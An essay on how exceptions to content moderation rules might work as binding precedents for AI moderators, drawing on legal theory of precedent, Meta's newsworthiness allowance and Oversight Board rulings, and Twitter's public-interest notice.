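# Exceptions to content moderation rules as precedents for AI moderators

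## Why rules have exceptions, and how a past decision can bind a later one

Content moderation is deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and which must come down. Large platforms publish written rules for this, but they occasionally make an exception and leave up a post that the wording of a rule would remove, usually because the public has an interest in seeing it. Some exceptions are clauses inside a rule, while others are decisions that staff make about a single post.

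Courts have long faced the same difficulty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a judge who settles a disputed point of law also creates a precedent, a past decision that counts as a reason to decide relevantly similar cases the same way. Platforms have borrowed parts of this practice. They have also begun to give more of the work to AI moderators, AI models that decide whether content breaks a platform's rules, either alone or before human review. If an AI moderator is allowed to depart from the written rule, people outside the company need a way to tell a principled exception from an arbitrary one, and precedent is an obvious candidate.

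### How a platform moderates a post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates posts using a written rulebook called the Community Standards, and other large platforms work in roughly the same way. In the early years, users reported posts and staff looked at them one by one, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Technology now removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it, according to Meta's *Detecting violations*, and more than 15,000 reviewers look at potential violations. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a machine-learning model first predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech or graphic violence, and a different system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer.

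Reviewers apply the company's rules as written. When a post is unusually prominent, or a rule seems to lead to a bad result, they can escalate the post to the staff who make policy. Meta also runs a separate review for high-visibility content. A user whose post is removed can appeal.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which a new system goes live only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. The Community Standards, user reports and appeals will all remain. People will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. Those decisions presumably include exceptions to rules today. That may change, because Meta also says the new systems are better at recognizing context and cultural nuance, which good exceptions largely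 depend on.

### A rule that is right in general and wrong here

Suppose a platform bans photographs of naked people. The ban is reasonable because many such images are pornographic, some show people who never agreed to appear in them, and a reviewer can spot nudity in seconds, whereas people would argue over every use of a ban on "degrading images". Then a newspaper posts a war photograph of soldiers standing around a captured man they have stripped. The picture is evidence of how an army treats its prisoners, and the public has a strong reason to see it. Facebook faced this kind of conflict in 2016 over the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War.

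The model correctly predicts nudity, and the reviewer correctly concludes that the rule covers the picture. A more accurate detector would only flag the photograph with more confidence, so the second step, the action that follows the prediction, ought to change.

People who write rules use a feature that is easy to see, such as nudity, to stand in for a harm that is harder to see. In some cases the feature appears without the harm, or together with something valuable. The same problem arises in law. Frederick Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), an introduction to legal reasoning by an American legal scholar, discusses a statute that required a filing "prior to December 31". A Mr. Locke filed on December 31 and lost his claim. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit sooner. The state's statute of wills contained no exception for murderers,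 but the court made one, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Schauer also lists cases in which courts let people inherit from someone whose death they had helped to cause, so an exception that one court finds compelling may not be made by another.

### Where to put the exception

A platform can write an exception into the rule itself, for example by banning nudity except in news photographs of armed conflict. Everyone can read such a clause in advance, and a reviewer or an AI moderator can apply it as fast as the rest of the rule. But its author has to anticipate future cases. This one doesn't cover a photograph of a famine, and it protects a war photograph that somebody reposts as news to humiliate the prisoner in it. Each fix adds another clause with its own borderline cases.

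Leaving the matter to judgment avoids all that drafting. The person deciding sees the whole post, including circumstances no drafter thought of, and can do what seems best. But two people may judge the same photograph differently, and with more than 15,000 reviewers some of them will. Judgment also gives power to whoever exercises it, a problem Schauer illustrates with a case about a search warrant. The police had a warrant for 2144 8th Street but searched 2124, and a court threw out the search. The case raises the question of whether police officers should have the power to decide for themselves which house a warrant means, so the ruling is less petty than it looks. A platform faces the same question about exceptions. Even if this photograph deserves one, somebody must have the authority to grant it, and that authority will also cover posts by politicians, advertisers and friends of the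 company.

Following past decisions is a middle course between these two. The platform keeps the first war photograph, records the facts and the reason, and treats that decision as a reason to keep similar photographs later. Nobody has to foresee every case, but later decision-makers must take the earlier decisions into account. The drawbacks are that someone has to find those decisions and argue about whether the new post resembles them, and that if the first decision was wrong, later ones repeat the error. A platform can also combine the methods, for example by turning a run of similar decisions into a written clause.

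### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Schauer uses a boiled egg to explain what it means for a precedent to bind. A cook who boils an egg for six minutes and likes the result will boil the next one for six minutes too. The cook has learned that six minutes works, but is not obliged to repeat it. A judge who follows an old decision because they find it persuasive is in the same position. Precedent in the strict sense begins when the judge thinks the earlier decision is wrong but must follow it anyway, because of where it came from or because it came first.

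Precedent also differs from analogy, the form of reasoning that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts at the centre of law. Schauer (2007) points out in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* that a precedent constrains even someone who disagrees with it, unlike an ordinary argument by analogy.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges with AI models. Both, it argues, draw on patterns in past material to deal with a new situation, and a model's training data is the counterpart of legal precedent. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out Schauer's distinction between learning from a past decision and being bound by it. A model trained on thousands of moderation decisions has learned from them as the cook learned from the egg. No particular decision obliges it to do anything, and a user who loses a post cannot point to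 the one it should have followed. To follow precedent in the strict sense, an AI moderator would need to have identifiable past decisions in front of it and some duty towards them.

A court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it by identifying a relevant difference in the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example from the law of trusts. A court rules that a person who received trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must return it. In a later case, the recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift to her detriment and the first recipient did not. It may not justify this by a fact that was also present in the first case, such as the recipient's good faith, because that would imply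 that the first decision was wrong. Its new ruling must also produce the original result when applied to the first case.

A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that the decision was wrong and no longer binding. In common-law systems, a lower court can distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it, and a court reconsidering its own decision usually needs a reason beyond believing that it made a mistake. On a platform, the natural arrangement would be to let reviewers and AI moderators distinguish earlier decisions, but allow only policy staff to overrule them.

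Following a precedent requires knowing what it was about, which can be hard to tell. In a British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. That decision could be about drinks, about things people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. According to the encyclopedia, the court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over another. If a platform records only "kept, newsworthy" under the photograph of the prisoner, later moderators have no such reasoning to consult, and they cannot tell whether the decision was about war photographs, newspapers or evidence of crimes.

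### The a fortiori test

In one kind of case, likeness to a past case is not open to argument. The philosopher John Horty isolated it in his formal work on precedent, which includes what he calls the reason model. He describes each case as a set of factors, each favouring one side or the other. A decision ranks the reasons for it above the reasons against it. A new case must come out the same way if it has at least the same reasons for that outcome and no further reasons against it. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, Latin for "with stronger reason".

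*When Precedents Clash* (2024) states the condition with sets. Write P⁺ for the factors that favour the outcome in the precedent and P⁻ for the factors against it, and N⁺ and N⁻ for the corresponding factors in the new case. The precedent applies when

P⁺ ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ P⁻.

With invented factors for the war photograph, the test works like this:

| Case | Reasons to keep | Reasons to remove | Outcome |
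|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | documents a war; newspaper posted it | nudity; face visible | kept |
| A | documents a war; newspaper posted it; prisoner agreed | nudity | must stay up |
| B | documents a war; newspaper posted it | nudity; face visible; caption mocks him | open |
| C | documents a war | nudity; face visible | depends on the reason given |

Case A has stronger reasons for the exception than the precedent did, and weaker reasons against it, so the moderator must leave the post up. In Case B the mocking caption is new, and the moderator may cite it to distinguish the precedent. The test then requires neither keeping the post up nor taking it down.

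Whether Case C must stay up depends on the reason given for the first decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes the reason model, in which a precedent consists of its facts, its outcome and a reason. The reason is the subset of favourable factors that the judge considered sufficient. Suppose the first moderator wrote that the photograph stays up because it documents a war. That reason alone outranks nudity and a visible face together, so Case C must stay up too, whoever posted it. If the reason instead includes every favourable factor, as in Horty's "result model", Case C remains open because no newspaper posted it. A platform that stores outcomes without reasons is in effect using this weaker model. Its precedents bind only cases that are at least as strong in every respect, and few new posts will qualify.

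The test has other limits. Somebody has to list the factors and decide which side each one favors, and most of the disagreement will be about those choices. The basic model treats each factor as either present or absent, while the cruelty of a caption comes in degrees. Past cases may also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a small example in which one case is decided for the plaintiff, and a second is decided for the defendant although it has more factors for the plaintiff and fewer for the defendant. In a third case, following the first would mean deciding for the plaintiff and following the second would mean deciding for the defendant, so the facts alone cannot settle it.

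*When Precedents Clash* notes that a decision from the same day or week cannot bind a later court, because that court has had no chance to take it into account. Courts can mostly ignore this problem, but platforms cannot, because thousands of moderation decisions may fall inside that window during a breaking news event.

### What speaks for precedent, and against it

Schauer's article "Precedent" (1987) is one of the standard discussions of why anyone should follow a decision for its own sake, and he returned to the subject in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. His *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* criticizes the argument most people give first, that like cases deserve like treatment, as nearly empty until someone supplies a criterion of likeness. In an example from his book, a red handbag and a blue one are alike for carrying things but different for matching a pair of shoes.

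The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separately objects that if the first decision was a mistake, the person who benefited was undeservedly lucky, and equality gives no reason to extend that luck to the next person. Equality has more force where the first decision-maker could acceptably have decided either way. The encyclopedia's example is the innocent buyer of stolen goods, whom some legal systems protect and others do not. Many moderation exceptions look like this. The public's interest in seeing how an army treats a prisoner and the prisoner's interest in not being on display can't be measured on a common scale, and sensible people could favor either one. But once the platform has let one newspaper keep the photograph up, a second newspaper with the same photograph has a legitimate complaint if the platform removes its copy.

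Schauer puts more weight on stability and predictability. He cites Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that settling a question usually matters more than settling it correctly. A company planning a deal needs to know what the law allows, and small improvements in the law rarely make up for losing that knowledge. A picture editor or a human rights archive deciding what to upload is in a similar position. The encyclopedia points out that one version of this argument is circular, because people are entitled to rely on past decisions only if the institution already follows them. A firm that orders stationery in January, for example, has not promised to order more in June. An institution can also announce that a decision sets no precedent. A platform that grants exceptions without explaining them has done much the same, since outsiders have nothing to rely on.

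Following past decisions also saves effort. Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court and later a Supreme Court justice, thought that judges would reach breaking point if every past decision could be reopened in every case. The point is stronger for a company that takes action on millions of posts a day. But the saving is smaller than it looks, because searching for precedents and arguing over their meaning also take work. Software makes the searching easy but helps much less with the arguing.

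But precedent also entrenches mistakes. Jeremy Bentham called following precedent "acting without reason", and Oliver Wendell Holmes found it revolting that a rule might survive only because someone laid it down in the time of Henry IV. Scientists do not repeat their predecessors' conclusions out of deference. The objection is stronger in the formal model, because the *a fortiori* test does not depend on whether the precedent was right. A mistaken exception therefore protects every later post with an equal or stronger claim, just as a sound one would.

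Defenders of precedent reply that people who now think the old decision was wrong may themselves be mistaken. If a court is no wiser today than it was ten years ago, its current view is poor evidence that its earlier one was wrong. This reply is fair for a court that hears lengthy argument both times, but much weaker for a platform whose first decision came from a hurried reviewer who spent a few seconds on it, or from a model the company has since replaced. How much a moderation precedent should bind later decisions depends on how much care went into it, and on whether someone has both the power to overrule it and a reason to review it.

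### Three separate tests

People who favour precedent for AI moderators tend to promise several benefits at once, but it is better to test for each one separately.

Consistency means that cases alike in every respect that matters get the same outcome. The simplest way to measure it is to give an AI moderator the same post many times and count how often the answer changes. A harder way is to use pairs of posts that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the date or the order of the sentences. A third is to apply the *a fortiori* test to the store of past decisions and count the cases that violate it, since in the result model a set of cases is consistent when none does. Meta's early figures for its new systems measure accuracy, not consistency. The company reports, for instance, that the systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer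 mistakes. A consistency score means little until someone has also checked the outcomes, because a moderator that removed every war photograph would be perfectly consistent.

Contestability means that the person affected can learn the reason for a decision, argue against it and have it changed. Measures of contestability include how many notices give a reason specific to the post, how many users can appeal, how long they wait and how many decisions change. The reversal rate alone is hard to interpret, because a high rate may reflect careless first decisions or lenient appeal reviewers. A more informative test is to submit matched appeals, some with a good argument and some with none, and compare how often they succeed. Where a platform claims to follow precedent, users must also be able to find and cite earlier decisions.

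Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct which exceptions were made, by whom and on what grounds. To measure it, a researcher could collect posts that plainly break the wording of a rule but are still online, then count how many have a public record of a deliberate exception, the person or system that made it, and the reason. The sample has to come from outside the platform's own list of exceptions, because that list leaves out the unrecorded ones, which an auditor most needs to find.

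## Facebook's newsworthiness allowance

Meta grants a newsworthiness allowance, an exception to its content rules, when it judges that the public interest in a post outweighs the risk of harm. It has published the procedure, a yearly count and four worked examples, so outsiders can check how well past exceptions predict later ones.

### One photograph and a new policy

In 2016 Facebook deleted the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked, burned girl running from an attack, after a Norwegian newspaper editor posted it as part of a series on war photography. Fortune (2016) reported that the company also deleted the editor's post about the deletion, blocked his account and took down a protest by Norway's prime minister. Facebook eventually apologized and explained that staff had removed the image, as its rule required, because it showed a naked child.

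That October, two of the company's vice presidents announced a new policy in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* (Kaplan and Osofsky, 2016). Facebook would allow more items that people find newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if these would otherwise violate its standards. The exceptions should not create safety risks or expose minors and unwilling adults to graphic images. Kaplan and Osofsky called newsworthiness "highly subjective" but did not define it or say who would decide what qualified. The company would work out the details with publishers, journalists, law enforcement and others.

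Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the current statement of the policy, still contains the words "highly subjective". Meta has not added a definition, but it now has a procedure.

### How a post gets an allowance

According to Meta's *Colombian Protest Video* (2021), any reviewer can escalate a potentially newsworthy post, but specialized teams decide whether to grant an allowance, because Meta thinks this reduces bias and subjectivity.

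Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings bind Meta on the post in question, while its recommendations do not. They describe several other ways for a post to reach the policy staff:

- In the Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video*, a user had contested the removal of a video of a badly wounded civilian, and the post went to policy staff two days after it appeared.
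- In the Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), Meta's security team was monitoring a war, came across a video on Twitter and then found the same video on Facebook.
- In the Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* (2026), the post came from a German news agency, and Meta gives media outlets and other high-profile users extra rounds of review.

The Armenian post had fewer than 100 views, and no user had reported it. Without the security team's search, Meta would probably never have noticed that the post broke a rule or considered an exception.

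The policy staff weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. They ask whether it reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, and whether it expresses a view that people are debating as part of a political process. They also consider the country's circumstances, such as an election or a war, whether the speech concerns government or politics, and whether the country has a free press. Press freedom matters because a post may be the only public record of an event where the state controls the newspapers. After the 2021 coup in Sudan, for example, Meta considered both the threats to the press and the internet blackout. No speaker is automatically newsworthy, not even a politician, although the speaker's identity can affect the decision.

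Meta also says it removes posts with some news value when leaving them up presents a risk of physical, emotional or financial harm, or a direct threat to public safety. Taken literally, this would defeat nearly every request, since a video of a charred body, for example, always carries some risk of emotional harm. In the decisions Meta has explained, it weighs harm against news value instead of treating any risk as grounds for removal. In the passport ruling, the Oversight Board found it unclear how Meta considers the various factors and asked the company to publish how it weights them.

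As an intermediate option, the staff can keep a sensitive post up behind a warning screen that viewers must click through. Meta can also block anyone under 18 from seeing it. This reduces the harm of granting an exception, but fewer people see the post. The screen protects viewers more than the person shown. The Oversight Board thought it also adequately protected the dignity of the wounded man in Sudan, but anyone who clicks through still sees his face.

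Granting an allowance doesn't guarantee that Meta will carry it out. Meta approved the Sudanese video on October 29, 2021, but somebody passed on the decision outside the usual system, and the post stayed down until December 2. The Armenian video was supposed to get its warning screen through a matching bank, a store of already judged content that Meta compares with new uploads so that copies automatically get the same treatment. That also failed, and staff added the screen by hand about a month later. An auditor would therefore have to check the posts as well as the list of approvals.

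An allowance can be narrow, covering one piece of content, or scaled, covering something broader such as a phrase. If demonstrators adopt a slogan that includes a banned word, Meta could protect every post containing the slogan at once. Such an allowance is closer to a new clause in the rule than to a precedent, because reviewers only have to recognize the phrase, not compare cases. A narrow allowance looks more like a court's decision on a single case, but Meta's published policy does not require staff to follow it in later cases.

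### The yearly count

Meta counts its allowances from June to June. The percentages below follow from its figures.

| Period | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | not given |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

Each of these counts came out in August. In late September 2026, the latest count on the page was still the 44 allowances for 2024–25, so there is no figure yet for the most recent year.

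The politicians' share of allowances more than tripled between 2022–23 and 2023–24, mainly because allowances for everyone else fell from 60 to 18. Everyone else's allowances then rose to 24 the following year. Over the same three years, allowances for politicians rose from 9 to 14 to 20.

The figures could mean that Meta now favors politicians, but there are other possible explanations. Reviewers may have escalated fewer posts by ordinary users. Meta may have written more exceptions into its rules, so that fewer ordinary posts needed an allowance. Or there may have been more elections.

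To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many requests Meta refused. If staff approved 20 of 50 posts by politicians and 24 of 30 others, for example, politicians fared worse. Meta doesn't publish refusals. It also leaves out the reasons for all but a handful of allowances, the rules that the posts broke and the countries they came from. It doesn't say how many posts its scaled allowances covered, so the six in 2024–25 could have protected a few dozen posts or several million. The totals include only decisions that Meta "documented".

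The Sudan case gives a rare indication of how often Meta grants the allowance. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had documented 17 allowances under its rule on violent and graphic content in the year before March 8, 2022. Under the same rule, it removed 90.7 million pieces of content in the first three quarters of 2021. That is more than five million removals for every allowance, though the periods do not quite match. Most of those removals presumably involved nothing of public interest, so the ratio is not an error rate. Still, the Board found it unlikely that only 17 such posts worldwide deserved to stay up, and its doubt seems justified, since there was a coup in Sudan that year and there were wars elsewhere.

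### The four published examples

Meta gives reasons for four allowances. Three of them take only a few sentences.

Media outlets in Colombia shared a video of alleged police brutality during protests, with a slur audible in the background. The slur broke the hate speech rule, but Meta kept the video because the public interest outweighed the harm of hearing an incidental slur. The video was also graphic, so Meta added a warning screen and restricted it to adults.

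Ukraine's Defense Ministry posted a video that briefly shows an unidentified charred body. Meta normally removes such images as graphic violence, but it kept this one because it documented an ongoing armed conflict. It limited the video to adults and put it behind a warning screen. The short shot and the body's anonymity presumably helped, though Meta mentions both without saying whether they affected its decision.

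A federal deputy in Brazil posted about a fire at a historic cinema and blamed the government for neglecting it. The post included a clip from the film *Xica da Silva* that shows a woman's nipples. In the post's favor, Meta cited the film's artistic value and the deputy's political criticism. Against it, Meta mentioned only a "potential for harm", without saying what the harm might be.

The Oversight Board's ruling on the fourth example, the Armenian video, gives much more detail than Meta's short account. A page that documents alleged war crimes posted the video in October 2022, during the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In it, Azerbaijani soldiers, their faces covered by black squares, search rubble and find Armenian soldiers, some injured and some apparently dead. The Armenians' faces are visible. At the end, somebody shouts abuse at an injured man and orders him to stand.

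Meta bans images that identify prisoners of war, and its internal guidance applies the ban even when users post them to condemn mistreatment. Being identified can humiliate a prisoner, and neighbors may shun or attack the family. The Third Geneva Convention also protects prisoners of war from insults and "public curiosity".

On the other side, the video was possible evidence of war crimes, and international organizations were using similar videos to press Azerbaijan to stop the mistreatment. Meta had no evidence that such videos were making things worse for prisoners in this conflict. It also reasoned that a prisoner recorded criticizing his own army runs a greater risk when he returns home than one whom the enemy is visibly abusing. The Board agreed and added that the footage gave the public proof that the men were alive.

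Other experts weighed the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. The IFHV, an institute for international law at Ruhr University Bochum, argued in a public comment that no compelling public interest justified making a prisoner identifiable, and that Meta had failed in its duty to protect him.

This example is public only because the Board recommended publishing one about prisoners of war. But Meta's page and the ruling differ on one of the reasons. According to Meta's page, similar content was available through other sources, which helped to show that the safety risks were low. According to the ruling, similar content was available *primarily through social media*, which counted in favor of keeping it. These facts are nearly opposite, because one more copy does little harm if the images are everywhere, but removing them destroys much of the evidence if they are only on social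 media. Someone relying on this precedent therefore can't tell whether it would help to show that the footage is easy to find elsewhere.

### Predicting the next decision

A careful reader might try to use the four published examples to predict what Meta will do with a new post. Other cases that went to the Oversight Board can test those predictions, although one of them is older than the examples.

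The Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* concerns a 22-second video from May 2021 that a regional news outlet's page had shared. Marchers chant against the country's president and a tax reform, and once call him a homophobic slur. The case closely resembles the published Colombian example, which involves the same rule and a slur in footage of a protest. But here the marchers used the slur deliberately, which is a further reason to remove the video. The chant itself is also political speech, unlike a slur in the background, and that is a further reason to allow it. The published examples don't settle which reason should prevail.

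Facebook had removed the post. It told the Board that no reviewer had escalated the post, which ruled out an allowance, and that the public interest would not have outweighed the harm anyway. The Board disagreed and ordered Facebook to restore the post.

The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) concerns an Urdu documentary, posted by the broadcaster Voice of America, that showed the names and faces of abused children. The nearest example is the Armenian video, which also exposed victims to raise awareness of serious crimes. Meta removed the documentary after 18 months and 21.8 million views. A majority of the Board thought that it should have received an allowance. A minority replied that the broadcaster could have covered the subject without names and faces. That argument would have some force against the Armenian video too, because whoever hid the captors'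 faces could also have hidden the prisoners'.

A Russian dissident tore up his passport at a press event in Germany, and a news agency posted a picture with his personal details visible. Meta kept the post up because the man had acted in front of cameras, had meant it as a political statement and had not reported the picture, and because the agency's caption explained the event properly. Meta does not rely on the exposed person's consent in any of the four examples, so a reader could not have known how much consent would count. A majority of the Oversight Board agreed with the decision, but a minority thought that the risk of fraud and online attacks outweighed the public interest. The minority also thought it far-fetched to infer consent, since the man had first tried to burn the passport, which would have destroyed the details.

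One case is easy to predict. The Oversight Board's *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* concerns a video from August 2023 in which a member of a Sudanese paramilitary group shows off a captured foreigner and threatens the group's enemies. The rule on prisoners applies, and nobody is documenting an abuse. A reader would expect Meta to remove it, and the Board ruled that it had to come down. (It also broke a separate rule against supporting dangerous organizations, so it is not a very demanding test.)

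Yet the video had stayed up until October, when the Board drew Meta's attention to it. Meta's systems had given the users' reports a low priority, so no human reviewed them, and Meta had not granted an exception. In September 2023, an outsider would have found both the Sudanese video and the Armenian one, which Meta had deliberately kept, still on Facebook. Both showed identifiable prisoners of war.

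The four examples predict the easy case and little else, partly because all of them are approvals. Under the *a fortiori* test, an approval can only oblige Meta to keep later posts with an equal or stronger claim to the allowance. A reader would need some refusals to learn how much harm is too much, and one published refusal in a case about prisoners would probably be more useful than several more approvals.

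The stated reasons also match Meta's list of factors poorly. None of the four accounts mentions an imminent threat to public health or safety, or the state of the press. Artistic value, which is not on the list, partly decided the Brazilian case. When the Oversight Board asked about other prisoners of war, Meta supplied criteria that look far more useful: whether the captive is a senior commander, whether publicity is in the prisoner's own interest, for instance because the family has reported him missing, and whether the post raises awareness of abuses. A human rights group could use these criteria, but they appear in the Board's ruling and not on Meta's own page on newsworthiness.

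### Why Meta keeps exceptions rare

In the passport case, Meta gave its fullest defense of keeping exceptions rare. It was explaining why its privacy rule has no general exception for protest, but most of the argument also applies to newsworthiness. Exceptions that depend on intent or consent require someone to assess each case. Automated systems "cannot easily distinguish" harmful from harmless intent, and even human reviewers may struggle to be consistent. A broad exception would also invite abuse, since a person who wants to expose an enemy's passport number could claim to be protesting. Meta therefore prefers a strict rule for everyone, with a few specialists who can make exceptions for the posts that matter most.

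This is a reasonable case for giving the final decision to a small team. Ten people who talk to each other will probably be more consistent than 15,000 who don't. But the team only sees the posts others send it, so even if its decisions are consistent, luck may determine which posts it considers. The Colombian chant never reached it. After that case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish criteria for when a reviewer should escalate a post. Meta replied that it had already published them, and pointed to its list of factors. The Board later noted that the list covers how the policy staff decide, not when a reviewer should escalate a post to them.

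Meta made only 44 allowances in a year, so it could also publish a paragraph explaining each one in a document shorter than many of the Board's rulings. Some of the reasoning might help people disguise abuse as protest, and some might draw attention to a prisoner or a victim, but neither worry seems to apply to most of the 20 allowances for politicians. A user who wants to contest the removal of a post currently has only four examples to compare it with, out of the more than 200 allowances Meta has counted since 2021. The Board warned in the Sudan case that without clear principles and examples, the allowance was likely to be applied arbitrarily.

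The Board has preferred to write recurring exceptions into the rules. In the Sudan case, it asked Meta to allow footage that documents human rights abuses, with a warning screen. In the passport case, a majority wanted an exception for adults who reveal their own details as political protest.

Meta has no dedicated classifier for personal details, so many posts that break the privacy rule presumably go unnoticed. The Oversight Board recommends that Meta use its new AI systems to find them, and that it add the exception for protest only after it has developed the technology to recognize such cases. If detection improves before Meta adds the exception, the company will start to remove protest posts that it overlooks today, and the people who posted them will depend on an allowance that it grants a few dozen times a year.

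## Exceptions for the speaker and exceptions for the context: Twitter, Meta's cross-check and YouTube

Meta's newsworthiness allowance only helps a post that reaches the right team. Large platforms have chosen which posts get that attention in different ways. Twitter, now X, reserved its public-interest exception for politicians and labeled the posts it kept. Meta gave extra reviews to accounts on a private list. YouTube bases its exception on the context in which a video shows something, regardless of who uploads it.

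### Twitter's public-interest notice

Twitter made exceptions for politicians before it published a procedure for doing so. In 2017, for example, it cited newsworthiness when it left up a tweet in which Donald Trump threatened North Korea. In June 2019, Twitter admitted that it hadn't been clear when or how it made such decisions, and introduced a notice to fix this.

The notice was a screen that covered the tweet until the reader clicked through. On it, Twitter named the rule the tweet broke and explained that it had kept the tweet up in the public interest. According to Fortune (2019), only government officials and candidates for office who had verified accounts with more than 100,000 followers qualified. Staff from the safety, legal, public policy and regional teams decided whether a tweet deserved the notice. If they decided against it, the account owner had to delete the tweet. Twitter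 also stopped recommending tweets with the notice and kept them out of some parts of the app, which reduced their reach.

Twitter argued that people need to see what their leaders say to respond and hold them accountable. This is a decent argument because, although a president's threat is more dangerous than a stranger's, deleting it hides from voters that he made it. Axios' *Twitter's "rules" essentially give elected officials a free pass* (2019) was more critical, arguing that it was hard to tell where Twitter drew a line, if it drew one at all. Twitter replied to such criticism in October 2019 that some violations would lead to action against any account. In other cases involving world leaders, it would "err on the side of leaving the content up" if there was a clear public interest.

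Eleven months passed before Twitter used the notice on any head of state, according to ARTICLE 19's *Social media*, a commentary by a free-speech organization. Three of Trump's tweets from 2020 show how it worked:

- On May 29, Trump called protesters in Minneapolis "THUGS", and Twitter found that the tweet glorified violence. Savov and Capel (2020) quote the notice, which told readers that "it may be in the public's interest for the Tweet to remain accessible". Users could still share the tweet with a comment of their own, but they couldn't like it, reply to it or simply retweet it, according to The Hill's *Twitter puts warning on Trump ‘THUGS’ tweet, says it violates standards*.
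- On June 23, he promised "serious force" against anyone who tried to set up an autonomous zone in Washington. Fortune (2020) confirmed with a spokesperson that the threat was what broke the rules.
- On August 23, he posted a tweet about mail drop boxes that broke the rule on election misinformation. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action* found that some programs for reading Twitter, including TweetDeck, displayed the tweet without the notice.

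The policy on Twitter's website in January 2021 separated rules where exceptions were more likely from rules where they were less likely. Glorifying violence was in the stricter group, and Twitter promised to err on the side of removal there. Election integrity was also in that group, and a tweet that broke that rule was "very unlikely" to stay up. A reader of the policy would therefore have expected the May and August tweets to come down. The outcome for the June tweet depended on how Twitter classified it. The policy was strict about threats of violence and more lenient about abuse, and Twitter treated this threat as abuse.

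The policy allowed rare exceptions, and a sitting president in an election year is arguably as rare a case as any. But Twitter kept making exceptions for the same president, Donald Trump. In January 2021 it banned him permanently, the first time it had banned a head of state under this policy. Neither he nor anyone else could tell much from the earlier notices about how many exceptions a politician could get.

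### What the notice recorded

For a single tweet, the notice was better for auditing than anything Meta offers with its allowance. Anyone who found the tweet could see that Twitter thought it broke a particular rule and had deliberately left it up. But the notice didn't identify who had made the decision, and its reason was boilerplate, so a person whom the tweet attacked got no specific explanation of why it stayed up. In October 2019, Twitter announced that its general statement would replace comments on individual decisions. According to a Vice article quoted in the MetaFilter thread *This post may include sensitive content* (2019), users could not appeal a notice.

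Twitter also never gave a proper count. In January 2021, its policy page still had the statement that it had used the exception "less than five times in 2018", the year before the notice existed, and no figure for 2019 or 2020. *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), covers 36,218 tweets by American politicians and political organizations from the first 16 days of November 2020. Twitter had put the stricter of its two kinds of warning on 44 of them, including 16 of Trump's. Some of these may not have been public-interest notices, but the 2018 figure was clearly a poor guide to how often Twitter used the exception by then.

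After a Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz asked Twitter for the number of actions it had taken against candidates and officials of each party, with the account, content and reason for each. Twitter replied that it didn't track its users' party affiliation, and referred him to its general transparency reports. It also pointed out that its decisions are often visible because the platform is public. That is true of individual tweets, but anyone who wanted to find all the exceptions would have had to search hundreds of millions of tweets a day.

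In July 2019, less than three weeks after Twitter announced the notice, Trump tweeted that four Democratic congresswomen should "go back" to the places they came from. Twitter's policy on abuse of immigrants listed "go back to where you came from" as an example of a violation. Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on safety policy at the company, later testified to Congress that Twitter overrode her finding that the tweet broke the rule, then removed the phrase from the policy (Michigan Public, 2023). If she is right, Twitter avoided recording an exception by changing the rule to fit the tweet, and a researcher who later compared Trump's tweets with the policy would have found no exception. An auditor would need dated copies of the rules, including the examples that reviewers use, to catch this.

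X still has a public-interest policy, which it revised in October 2023, during the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, as MobileSyrup reported. As of June 2026, the policy page differs from the old one in several ways.

| | January 2021 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | verified, over 100,000 followers | "high profile" |
| Who qualifies | officials, candidates and nominees | the same, plus registered political parties |
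| Who is consulted | leaders from other teams, with backgrounds in fields such as human rights, journalism and law | only the safety team |
| Count | under five in 2018 | none |

Most of these changes make the exception harder to check. Anyone could verify a follower count, but only X knows what it considers high profile.

Both versions contain the sentence "every decision we make sets a new precedent" and a prediction that a "case history" will make later decisions easier. The June 2026 page lists no cases. X may well keep such a history internally, and it may help staff be consistent, but politicians and the people they attack can't cite precedents that only X can read.

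### Facebook's presumption for politicians

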